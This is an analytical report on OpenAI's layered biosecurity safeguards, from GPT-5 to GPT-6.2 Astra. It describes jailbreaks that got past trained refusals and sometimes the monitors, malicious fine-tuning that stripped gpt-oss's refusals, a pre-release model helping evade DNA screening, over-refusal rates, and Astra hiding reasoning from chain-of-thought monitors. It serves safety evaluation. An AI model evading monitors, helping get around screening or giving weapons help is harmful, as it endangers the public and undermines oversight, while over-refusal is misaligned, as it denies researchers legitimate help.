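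Gray Swan's participants made 28,367 attempts to get answers on ten topics related to biological weapons, and 277 of these produced high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two had been misgraded as jailbreaks. Participants ran into a block about once every four messages.

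If the 58 real jailbreaks were independent, catching all of them would show with 95% confidence that the monitor's miss rate is below about 5%. But they represent only six kinds of jailbreak, and a seventh kind might get past the monitor every time.

The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that overcame gpt-5-thinking's refusals without making its answers less capable, but the monitor flagged the content. These are the clearest cases of a separate safeguard working after training had failed completely.

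### When every safeguard failed

The institute also found one jailbreak that evaded every layer, and OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the system card. OpenAI argued, as it had with ChatGPT agent, that it would eventually have banned a real attacker for their attempts.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes failures caused by errors in the product's configuration rather than by the judgment of the model or the monitor. The errors allowed harmful content to enter or leave without triggering moderation, so even a perfect monitor couldn't have blocked it. UK AISI found the errors by testing the whole product, and OpenAI fixed them.

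FAR.AI spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 through the API, and its account sounds more serious than OpenAI's. In the system card, OpenAI reported a "potential" attack that bypassed the monitoring but made the answers substantially worse, and said that FAR.AI had found no attack that got past every layer while keeping the quality high. FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), says that it "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before release. Both accounts can be true if the bypass produced poor answers, but FAR.AI mentioned no loss of quality. It did consider GPT-5's safeguards stronger than o3's.

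The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GPT-5's biological capabilities and safeguards, but OpenAI's system card gives no separate results for those tests. The CAISI findings that OpenAI did describe are two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent that could let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

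By the failure test, the monitor was the more important safeguard against skilled attackers. Testers repeatedly got past GPT-5's training, and the monitor would have stopped most of the useful answers they obtained. In the few cases where the monitor failed too, OpenAI relied on account bans and quick fixes.

OpenAI kept looking for such cases after the release. In September, its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten biology and chemistry questions. The overall approach stayed largely the same for GPT-5.2 in December, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

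### A model that OpenAI cannot recall

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two text-only models. The larger fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes. Once someone has downloaded a model, OpenAI can't add new safeguards to that copy or revoke access to it. It also can't monitor what the person asks, and there is no account to ban. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that people can modify open-weight models in general however they like and use them without oversight, and that nobody can reverse their spread.

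OpenAI built safeguards into the gpt-oss models by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data and using deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse. On known jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, the larger model scored between 0.979 and 0.993, about the same as o4-mini. But these scores are for the model as OpenAI released it, and an attacker can change it.

### What developers have to add

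OpenAI called its report a model card rather than a system card because others would build and maintain the systems around gpt-oss. It warned that, in some contexts, developers would need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. The card lists several weaknesses that developers have to handle, but it doesn't specify a biology monitor.

OpenAI did not directly train the gpt-oss models to keep their chain of thought acceptable, because such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. The chain of thought may therefore contain material that OpenAI's policies disallow, and developers should filter or summarize it before showing it to users. They can also build monitors that read it.

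gpt-oss also follows a developer's safety instructions less reliably than o4-mini. In one test, a user tried to make the model break a rule in its system message. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78.0% of the time and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. Developers who rely on the system message to prevent misuse will therefore get less protection. OpenAI noted that developers can train the models further to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, and it later released gpt-oss-safeguard for developers who want a separate filter.

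These measures protect a product from its users, but they don't stop someone who downloads gpt-oss to misuse it, because that person decides which safeguards to run.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

To test what such a person could achieve, OpenAI retrained the larger model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

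OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. To increase its biological capability, OpenAI also trained it to search the web and work on biology tasks, with extra practice in finding errors in laboratory protocols, its weakest area. OpenAI did not release the retrained model.

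The team then compared the model with human experts on four tests:

| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about five stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Multiple-choice questions on little-known practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% for the 80th-percentile expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
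| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the experts' consensus | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for the 80th-percentile expert | Below the baseline |

The first row shows that the trained refusals give little protection against a capable attacker. The released model scored 0% on those questions because it refused to answer, but after retraining it outscored the experts. The retrained model was still worse than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, which OpenAI gave as a main reason for placing it below High.

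Wallace and colleagues also found that the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI also considered whether gpt-oss would give attackers much that they didn't already have. On most biology tests, another downloadable model, such as DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss did significantly better. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

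### Why the release depended on limited capability

Neither kind of safeguard can be relied on once people download gpt-oss. OpenAI has no monitor on downloaded copies, and its own researchers were able to remove the model's refusals. Filtering the training data doesn't seem to have helped much either. Wallace and colleagues had roughly halved the data gpt-oss received from several biology datasets, but it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not reduced this way.

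OpenAI could release gpt-oss because it judged that the model would not meet the High threshold even if an attacker removed the safeguards, and that similar models were already available. The model's refusals still matter for ordinary users and for developers who don't modify it, but the case for release did not depend on the refusals surviving an attack.

The different ratings for gpt-oss and GPT-5 are somewhat awkward. In SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss and the helpful-only GPT-5 both performed about as well as o3 on average, yet OpenAI treated only GPT-5 as High. There are some reasons for the difference, as SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss less reliable and thorough than o3 overall, and OpenAI expected GPT-5 to become more capable with later updates.

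The precaution was also much easier to take with GPT-5, because OpenAI had already built monitors that it could put around the model. A High rating for gpt-oss would probably have prevented its release. OpenAI therefore had a strong incentive to find gpt-oss below the threshold, which makes it more important that outsiders can check where the threshold lies.

### METR's criticism and OpenAI's reply

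METR (2025) reviewed the retraining method before the release and published its account in October, after OpenAI approved it under a nondisclosure agreement. The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and considered six highly urgent. OpenAI fully carried out five of those six. For instance, it fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance and added the training on protocol errors.

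The sixth recommendation was to provide clear criteria for rating a model High. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, which made that test seem especially important. OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

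This reply doesn't resolve the problem. Setting a threshold in advance can stop a company from moving it after seeing a model's scores, but outsiders can't confirm that the company kept to a secret threshold. Including safeguards among the factors also blurs the Preparedness Framework's distinction between what a model can do and how well OpenAI protects it.

OpenAI had a better answer to the concern about relying on ProtocolQA. One recommendation was to drop the test from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it provided a unique safety signal, and added TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols not available online. Both o3 and the retrained gpt-oss also fell short on the new test, so the finding that gpt-oss was below High no longer depended on a single test.

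None of the reviewers repeated the retraining. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organizations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do so. Reviewing the method was a reasonable alternative, but it could not show whether a different team would have produced a more dangerous model.

### What the test leaves open

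Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The test also did not cover better-funded groups, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then releases the new weights for others to build on.

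Anyone who has kept a copy of gpt-oss can also retrain it with better methods as they appear. OpenAI can patch GPT-5's monitor when someone finds a new jailbreak, but it can't correct the copies of gpt-oss that people already have if it turns out to have misjudged the model.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with other open models. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the best existing one on a biology test. Every developer could say its release made little difference, but ten releases would raise the best score by 30 points. They therefore urged developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk. They also warned that even small open models might eventually reach High.

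Refusals may also hide greater dangerous capabilities in larger open models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested models from two open families, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards substantially increased the models' dangerous capabilities in biochemistry and cybersecurity, and the increase was greater for larger models.

If a future open-weight model reached High, OpenAI would have trouble making any of the three claims in its framework. It could not monitor how people used the model or restrict access to trusted users. It could claim robustness only if the safe behavior survived retraining, and the refusals did not survive it in the gpt-oss experiment. Wallace and colleagues suggest researching models that resist harmful retraining and investing in other ways to protect society against biological threats.

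## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI first strengthened the filters around its models and then the models themselves. It previewed GPT-5.6 in June and released it widely in July. GPT-5.6 had a new kind of classifier, but its trained behavior in biology was slightly less safe. GPT-6 Astra followed in September with similar filters and much stronger trained refusals. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had significantly improved the system-level cybersecurity protections for GPT-5.6, then "invested further into the model layer" for Astra. The biology results show a similar pattern.

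GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treats all three as High in biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first gave them only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

OpenAI's earlier biology monitors read text. Activation classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes each piece of text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how they work on Sol and Terra:

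1. While the model writes, the classifier looks for patterns suggesting that harmful content may be about to appear.
2. If it finds one, the system stops sending text to the user.
3. A separate check decides whether the content is in fact harmful.
4. If it is, the system blocks the rest of the answer. If not, the text starts appearing again.

This solves a problem with the moderation endpoint, whose scores arrive too late when an app displays an answer word by word. It also makes false alarms less disruptive, because a researcher whose answer sets one off may notice only a short delay. OpenAI can therefore make the classifier sensitive and use the second check to filter out false alarms. For example, if the classifier pauses 2% of harmless biology answers and the second check wrongly blocks 5% of those, only one harmless biology answer in 1,000 is lost. But a dangerous answer gets through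 if either step misses it.

Reading activations may also help against disguised requests. A user can hide a subject from a text classifier with code words, but the model must work out what they mean to give a useful answer, and its activations may reveal that meaning. The GPT-5.6 cards don't report recall separately for the activation classifiers, so they don't show how much this helps.

The patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune new classifiers for each one. It did not use the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Luna. It limits the pausing system to "higher risk use cases", which it does not define. It kept the system for Astra. When it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later in September, it gave each the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 model of the same name.

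### The revised two-tier monitor

OpenAI kept the two-tier design from ChatGPT agent but added to the first tier. On Sol, Terra and Astra, that tier combines topical classifiers that read text with classifiers that read activations. If any of them flags content, it goes to the second tier, a reasoning monitor. This makes the first tier less likely to miss biology content but gives the second tier more to review. OpenAI describes the reasoning monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

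For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported the combined recall of the two monitor tiers, which it had not done for ChatGPT agent. The test set mixed borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and artificial examples. Experts validated the examples. In biology, the monitor's recall was 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on the model's outputs and 94.8% overall.

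OpenAI does not define "overall", but it presumably means that the monitor flagged the prompt, the output or both. If those two checks failed independently, they would both miss only 1.3% of cases:

0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 0.013

The actual figure was 5.2%, four times as high. The monitor's failures on questions and answers seem to overlap, probably because a subject that is hard to recognize in a question is often hard to recognize in the answer too. Checking a conversation twice helps, but much less than you would expect from the separate figures.

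OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's precision in the GPT-5.6 cards, so readers can't tell how many legitimate conversations it flagged to reach this recall. OpenAI found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, and reported the same for Astra.

OpenAI also began testing the safeguards against the more advanced threats it associates with the Critical threshold. It wrote four confidential scenarios involving novel threats and used feedback on them from trusted outsiders to develop six test tasks. When red-teamers attempted the tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI called this an early result and said it was still trying to improve recall.

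### Help that only the monitor blocks

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wanted both the model and the monitor to withhold detailed high-risk help. In the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, OpenAI says the monitor restricts some dual-use help "beyond the refusal behaviors trained into our models". Its examples of such help are troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process.

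If the model's training permits a specific suggestion for the failing virus experiment, only the monitor can block the answer. If the monitor misses it, the user gets the suggestion, and OpenAI has to rely on a later review of the account.

The monitor is a backup for requests that the model should refuse, but it is the main safeguard for this kind of laboratory help. This lets OpenAI loosen the limit for laboratories with trusted access without retraining the model.

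Trained refusals still stop some dangerous work without the monitor. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the nonprofit SecureBio describes tests it ran with OpenAI's system-level biology filters switched off. A version of Sol without trained refusals occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. It also reliably found a way to get genetic sequences past a commercial tool that screens DNA orders, although the method would be inconvenient in practice. The launch candidate, which had trained refusals, declined the screening-evasion task outright.

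Filters can also block much legitimate work. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, agents judged whether biology tasks should be accepted or refused. In one setup with GPT-5.5, 60% of the routine tasks ended in refusal. The model caused one-third of those refusals. An API filter caused the rest by blocking the request before the model could decide, which is an unusual order. LatchBio had framed the tasks as a biosecurity evaluation, which may have made them look more suspicious than ordinary laboratory work.

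### A stricter boundary for risky accounts

OpenAI's earlier measures against worrying accounts, such as tighter blocking and bans, all work outside the model. With Astra, OpenAI added a measure that changes how the model answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the model with a modified biology boundary, which OpenAI can turn on in high-risk situations. Astra then gives limited, safe answers to a wider set of dual-use prompts. A similar boundary for cybersecurity makes the model refuse most of the dual-use requests it would normally help with. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the adjustment is for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

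For example, suppose the monitor has repeatedly blocked a user's questions about increasing the yield of a toxin. OpenAI might flag the account and turn on the stricter boundary. If the user then asks about the failing virus experiment, Astra may itself withhold the specific fix that it would write for someone else. The monitor still checks the answer, so two safeguards now cover the request instead of one. OpenAI can thus add protection where it has most reason to expect an attack.

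The measure combines both kinds of safeguard. Training determines how the model behaves under each boundary, but a system outside the model selects which boundary applies. A careful attacker who has never set off a monitor, or who opens a new account after a ban, would presumably face the standard boundary. The stricter one therefore can't make up for a monitor that fails to detect a dangerous user.

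Astra scored 0.977 for safe completion at the stricter boundary and 0.970 on dual-use prompts at the standard boundary. The two scores may not be comparable because a stricter policy counts more answers as unsafe. OpenAI gives no over-refusal score for the stricter setting, where one would expect over-refusal to be highest. A vaccine researcher whose account was wrongly flagged would face tighter limits from both the model and the monitor. OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field.

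### The biology results

OpenAI tested the trained models, without their monitors, on biology prompts from red-teaming, real use, and artificial examples kept out of training. The table shows the share of answers that were safe or, for benign prompts, were not over-refusals.

| Prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe answers | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use: safe answers | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
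| Benign: not over-refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 but much less likely to refuse harmless questions. The change from GPT-5.4 is larger. GPT-5.4 scored 0.961 on severe prompts and 0.955 on dual-use prompts, but only 0.696 on benign ones, so it refused nearly a third of the harmless questions. Sol scored 1.8 points lower on severe prompts and 4.4 points lower on dual-use prompts, but 29 points higher on benign ones. Good monitors make such a tradeoff easier to accept, although OpenAI does not give that as its reason for making it.

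Astra reversed the decline in safety. For every 1,000 severe prompts, Sol would give 57 unsafe answers and Astra would give two. For every 1,000 dual-use prompts, Sol would give 89 and Astra 30. The monitor therefore has far fewer mistakes to catch, though the remaining ones may be harder to recognize. OpenAI does not report how many prompts it used, so Astra's true rate for severe prompts could be somewhat higher or lower than two in 1,000.

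In its overview of Astra's safety, OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" on its safety tests in general, meaning that the model became safer without refusing more harmless requests. In biology, this is true compared with GPT-5.5 but not with Sol, because Astra refused 22 of every 1,000 benign prompts and Sol refused 11. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this is a slight regression.

Astra's refusals and limited answers also affected OpenAI's capability tests. On 60 multiple-choice questions about little-known practical knowledge and troubleshooting, it scored 63.3%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or limited answer as correct, to get a conservative upper estimate, the score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. On 156 written questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the same adjustment raised the score from 48.4% to 63.5%. Astra's training evidently leads it to withhold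 a good deal of laboratory knowledge even when no monitor is involved. This also makes its ability harder to measure, and OpenAI had to use a version trained not to refuse for some of its tests of the Critical threshold.

### Jailbreaks built to beat older models

The largest improvement was in resistance to jailbreaks. On a fixed set of attacks seeking severe biological help, GPT-5.5 resisted 12.1%, Sol 10.3% and Astra 98.2%. OpenAI ran this test, too, without its production safeguards.

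The low scores for the older models partly reflect how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI used attacker models, including an automated red-teamer called GPT-Red, to write prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. A test made from successful attacks on a model will make that model look weak. Suppose two models each fail against a random 10% of attacks. If testers keep only the attacks that beat the first model, it will resist none of them and the second will resist about 90%, even though the two are equally robust.

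OpenAI says the older models' scores do not represent how they perform in real use. Mowshowitz's *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* makes the same objection, pointing out that Astra had the advantage of moving last.

Two other results suggest that much of the improvement is real. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. OpenAI doesn't report results for each half, but Astra failed on only 1.8% of all the prompts. Even if every failure came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra would have resisted about 96% of that attacker's prompts.

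GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also came after the models that the prompts were built to defeat, but they resisted only 81.3% and 73.0% of the same attacks. The choice of target models therefore can't explain Astra's lead over them.

OpenAI also ran a harder test to see what happens when an attacker adapts to Astra, which a fixed set of prompts can't show. Automated attackers conversed with the model and adjusted their approach after each answer. The model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in every one of a given number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, but Mowshowitz noted that its worst-case results remained far from 100% and concluded that a determined person would jailbreak it. Mowshowitz regarded the monitoring outside the model as "the actual defensive plan".

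### Making the safeguards fail separately

OpenAI trains the model and the monitor separately to "decorrelate" them, so that a determined attacker who gets past the model is less likely to get past the monitor with the same method. Safeguards trained on the same examples could both be weak wherever those examples were poor.

Besides the shared safety policy, activation classifiers are tied to the model they monitor because they read its internal activity. If a prompt leads the model to treat a weapons question as an ordinary vaccine question, its activations may look ordinary too. A reasoning monitor that uses a different model to read the text might still detect the weapons question.

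The best way to measure decorrelation is to find attacks that beat the model and count how many the monitor stops. OpenAI came close to doing this for GPT-5.6, although in cybersecurity. It spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks:

| Condition | Tasks that Sol completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
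| Jailbreak, with blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original blocking on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI improved its safeguards | 0% |

The jailbreak bypassed Sol's training almost completely and barely reduced the model's ability. Blocking then prevented about 88% of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. Under the failure test, the system-level safeguards clearly mattered more than the training for this attack.

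The result may be less favorable in biology. A hacking task can involve hundreds of actions, which gives a monitor many chances to intervene, while a biology question may need only one answer. The final 0% also applies only to an attack that OpenAI already knew about. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

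Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that made Astra give disallowed help while preserving its abilities. They could see when each safeguard blocked them, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. Because they attacked the model and its safeguards together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Astra's training.

### What SecureBio found with BioTIER

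SecureBio's benchmark, BioTIER, tests the whole product, including its safeguards, from outside. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) describes 542 prompts written by 15 experts. A model should refuse 398 of them when general users ask. Of these, 249 concern the gravest risks, such as obtaining live pathogens, and 149 concern dual-use research. The other 144 are harmless and should get an answer, though many touch on sensitive subjects.

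Each BioTIER prompt is a single question, normally put to a model ten times. If the API reports a block, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models vote on whether the answer contains the substance the user asked for. A warning followed by the requested information counts as an answer. General information in place of the requested details counts as a refusal, so BioTIER gives safe completions credit for leaving out the dangerous part.

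| Model | Refused, of prompts it should refuse | Answered, of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

If SecureBio used all 398 prompts each time, Sol answered about 135 that it should have refused and Astra about 68. Astra also refused about five more of the 144 harmless prompts. OpenAI's own biology tests show the same tradeoff, with Astra safer but somewhat less helpful.

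These scores do not mean that Astra gives dangerous help 17% of the time. SecureBio decided for itself what a model should refuse, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of the dual-use answers. All 68 answers could come from the dual-use group, or some could concern the gravest risks. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models they tested always answered questions on one theme in the gravest group. They also did not judge whether answers were accurate or detailed enough to use, and SecureBio noted that Sol's answers varied substantially in risk.

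The combined score also cannot show whether the model or a filter produced a refusal. OpenAI's reasoning monitor performed about as well for Astra as for GPT-5.5, so better training probably explains much of the gain, but new activation classifiers may have contributed.

Marshall and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the prompts in May 2026 but only 52.3% on July 2, with the same prompts and grading. They don't establish what caused the drop. Sol's 66% therefore looks like no progress compared with the May result, but a large improvement compared with the July one. Over the same period, the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes that rise to new API-level blocks, which didn't affect how often the model answered harmless prompts. A company can evidently change how safe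 a product is without releasing a new model, so results from launch day can go out of date.

Other developers have chosen different balances. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should refuse but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, refused 5.6% of the prompts it should refuse. Someone who only needs information that DeepSeek can provide has no reason to jailbreak Astra, so OpenAI's safeguards matter most for help that weaker models can't give.

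### What OpenAI's wording covers

OpenAI describes the role of training differently for different dangers. For everyday harms such as hate, sexual content and advice on self-harm, it generally tests safe completions without system-level safeguards, "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar". It therefore expects the trained model to be acceptably safe by itself, even though it also uses other protections. Exceptions include the tests for users under 18, which OpenAI ran with its protections for teenagers in place.

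OpenAI calls the safeguards it trains into Astra "one layer of defense" against catastrophic misuse, including biological weapons. It says they provide "a strong online safeguard" alongside monitors, access controls and action against accounts. OpenAI therefore describes training as more than a minor measure, without giving it primary responsibility.

OpenAI had used the same words for GPT-5.6 two months earlier. Since then, measured resistance to the severe biology jailbreaks had risen from about 10% to 98%. Even if the jailbreak test exaggerates the change, the balance between the safeguards had shifted considerably, and the wording test would miss this because OpenAI's description stayed the same.

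In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that it views "model alignment as the primary lever to prevent potential misaligned behavior", by which it means harmful actions that the model takes without a user's authorization. This statement does not describe OpenAI's position on biological weapons.

Monitoring for misalignment has practical limits, which are reasons to rely more on training. The misuse monitor can block a dangerous answer before the user sees it. The misalignment monitor runs while an agent works and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that the agent may cause harm before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its chain of thought reveals, so monitoring that depends on reading the model's reasoning is less reliable.

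## GPT-6.2 Astra tested with its biology classifiers switched off

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. Before the release, SecureBio tested several versions of Astra, some with all their biology safeguards and some with one or both kinds removed. By comparing the versions, SecureBio could tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

The main results appear in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2. SecureBio received access on October 26 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13.

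### One checkpoint, several sets of safeguards

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. All the variants came from the same underlying checkpoint, so they should have had much the same knowledge of biology. They differed in their safeguards:

- The "railfree" variant had neither trained biology safeguards nor biology classifiers. OpenAI has not released it.
- The variants with classifiers off kept their trained behavior, but OpenAI had disabled the system-level biology classifiers. SecureBio tested an initial version and an updated one.
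- The production variants had both kinds of safeguard. SecureBio tested three of them.

Comparing the railfree variant with one that has only its classifiers off shows what the training contributes, and comparing the classifiers-off variant with a production variant shows what the classifiers add. The railfree variant also shows what an attacker could get from the model if every safeguard failed.

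The results don't include a railfree model with working classifiers, which would show how much the classifiers catch by themselves. On one task, the initial variant was a fair substitute because its training hardly ever made it refuse.

### From 2.1% to 100%

That task concerns the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA for laboratories check orders for dangerous sequences, and the Advanced Screening Evasion benchmark tests whether an AI agent can get around these checks. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent had treated help with evading such checks as weaponization.

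| Variant | Trained safeguards | Biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | No | Off | 0% |
| Classifiers off, initial | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated | Yes | Off | 100% |
| Production (three variants) | Yes | On | 100% |

Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this task with their classifiers off. The initial GPT-6.2 variant refused about one in 48. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided the updated variant, which refused every request.

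The production variants refused every request throughout the assessment because of system-level blocks. Someone who tested only these variants would have recorded a 100% refusal rate both before and after the fix, and would not have learned that the training had stopped working on this task.

In some cases, the initial variant replaced the dangerous sequence in the request with a harmless one and then continued to help with evading the screening. SecureBio thought the substitution could reduce the direct risk, but that the same help might still work for harmful sequences. The behavior resembles a safe completion, except that the model removed the sequence when it should have withheld the help with evasion.

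OpenAI had a week between the preliminary findings and the updated variants. It could have restored the refusals through further training, or by adjusting a boundary already trained into the model, like the stricter one it can turn on for risky accounts. If the boundary is adjustable, OpenAI needs to make sure nobody loosens it by mistake.

### The underlying ability

The variants refused at different rates but had similar knowledge. The four that SecureBio plotted scored between about 59% and 62% on its Virology Capabilities Test, far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions from these scores because counting them as wrong would make a more cautious variant look less capable.

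The initial variant scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test and on a newer version that is harder to pass with shortcuts. It did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the screening task, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. SecureBio concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was still highly capable but not a distinct step up in biology. The weak refusals were therefore a serious safeguard problem, because the model already had so much capability that needed to be withheld.

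OpenAI also used a railfree model to look for more advanced dangers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise with two leading experts in pandemic science. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialized knowledge who was looking for ideas. They found that the model struggled to combine known biology into new threats.

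In another test, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out without further guidance. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from its own mistakes. The test is relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which a model can reach by completing the whole process of making a dangerous agent. According to a passage Turner quotes, OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning.

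### What one benchmark cannot show

A perfect score on the screening task is good news, but a model can evidently learn to recognize one kind of dangerous request very well and still miss many others. GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on that task, yet even with its production safeguards it failed to refuse about one in six of the BioTIER prompts that it should have refused.

The updated variant's score has another weakness, because OpenAI knew which behavior SecureBio had found. If it corrected only that behavior, other gaps of the same kind may remain. A better check would test high-risk requests, with the classifiers off, on subjects the testers had not mentioned to OpenAI. SecureBio's virologists did question the variants by hand, which can reveal problems that a fixed benchmark misses. None of these scores measures how often a persistent attacker would succeed with a jailbreak.

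BioTIER covers much more of biology. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), a model should refuse to help general users with the benchmark's dual-use topics, but verified researchers should have access to them. SecureBio now repeats the benchmark regularly to track how models change after release. Between October 29 and November 5, 2026, the share of the 144 harmless prompts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while its refusals of dangerous prompts barely changed. Over about a month, the share of prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused, among those it should refuse, fell from 88.5% to about 80%.

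SecureBio can count API-level blocks separately from refusals that the model writes, and it traced both changes to the number of blocks. This indicates that the developers had adjusted their filters. Most of the other models SecureBio tracked were steady over the same period. But a block hides what the model would have written, so BioTIER can't replace a test with the classifiers off.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6.2

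OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the two GPT-6.2 models. It rated both High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI disclosed that jailbreak resistance had regressed and that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, welcomed the plain disclosure and thought the change had partly fixed the problem.

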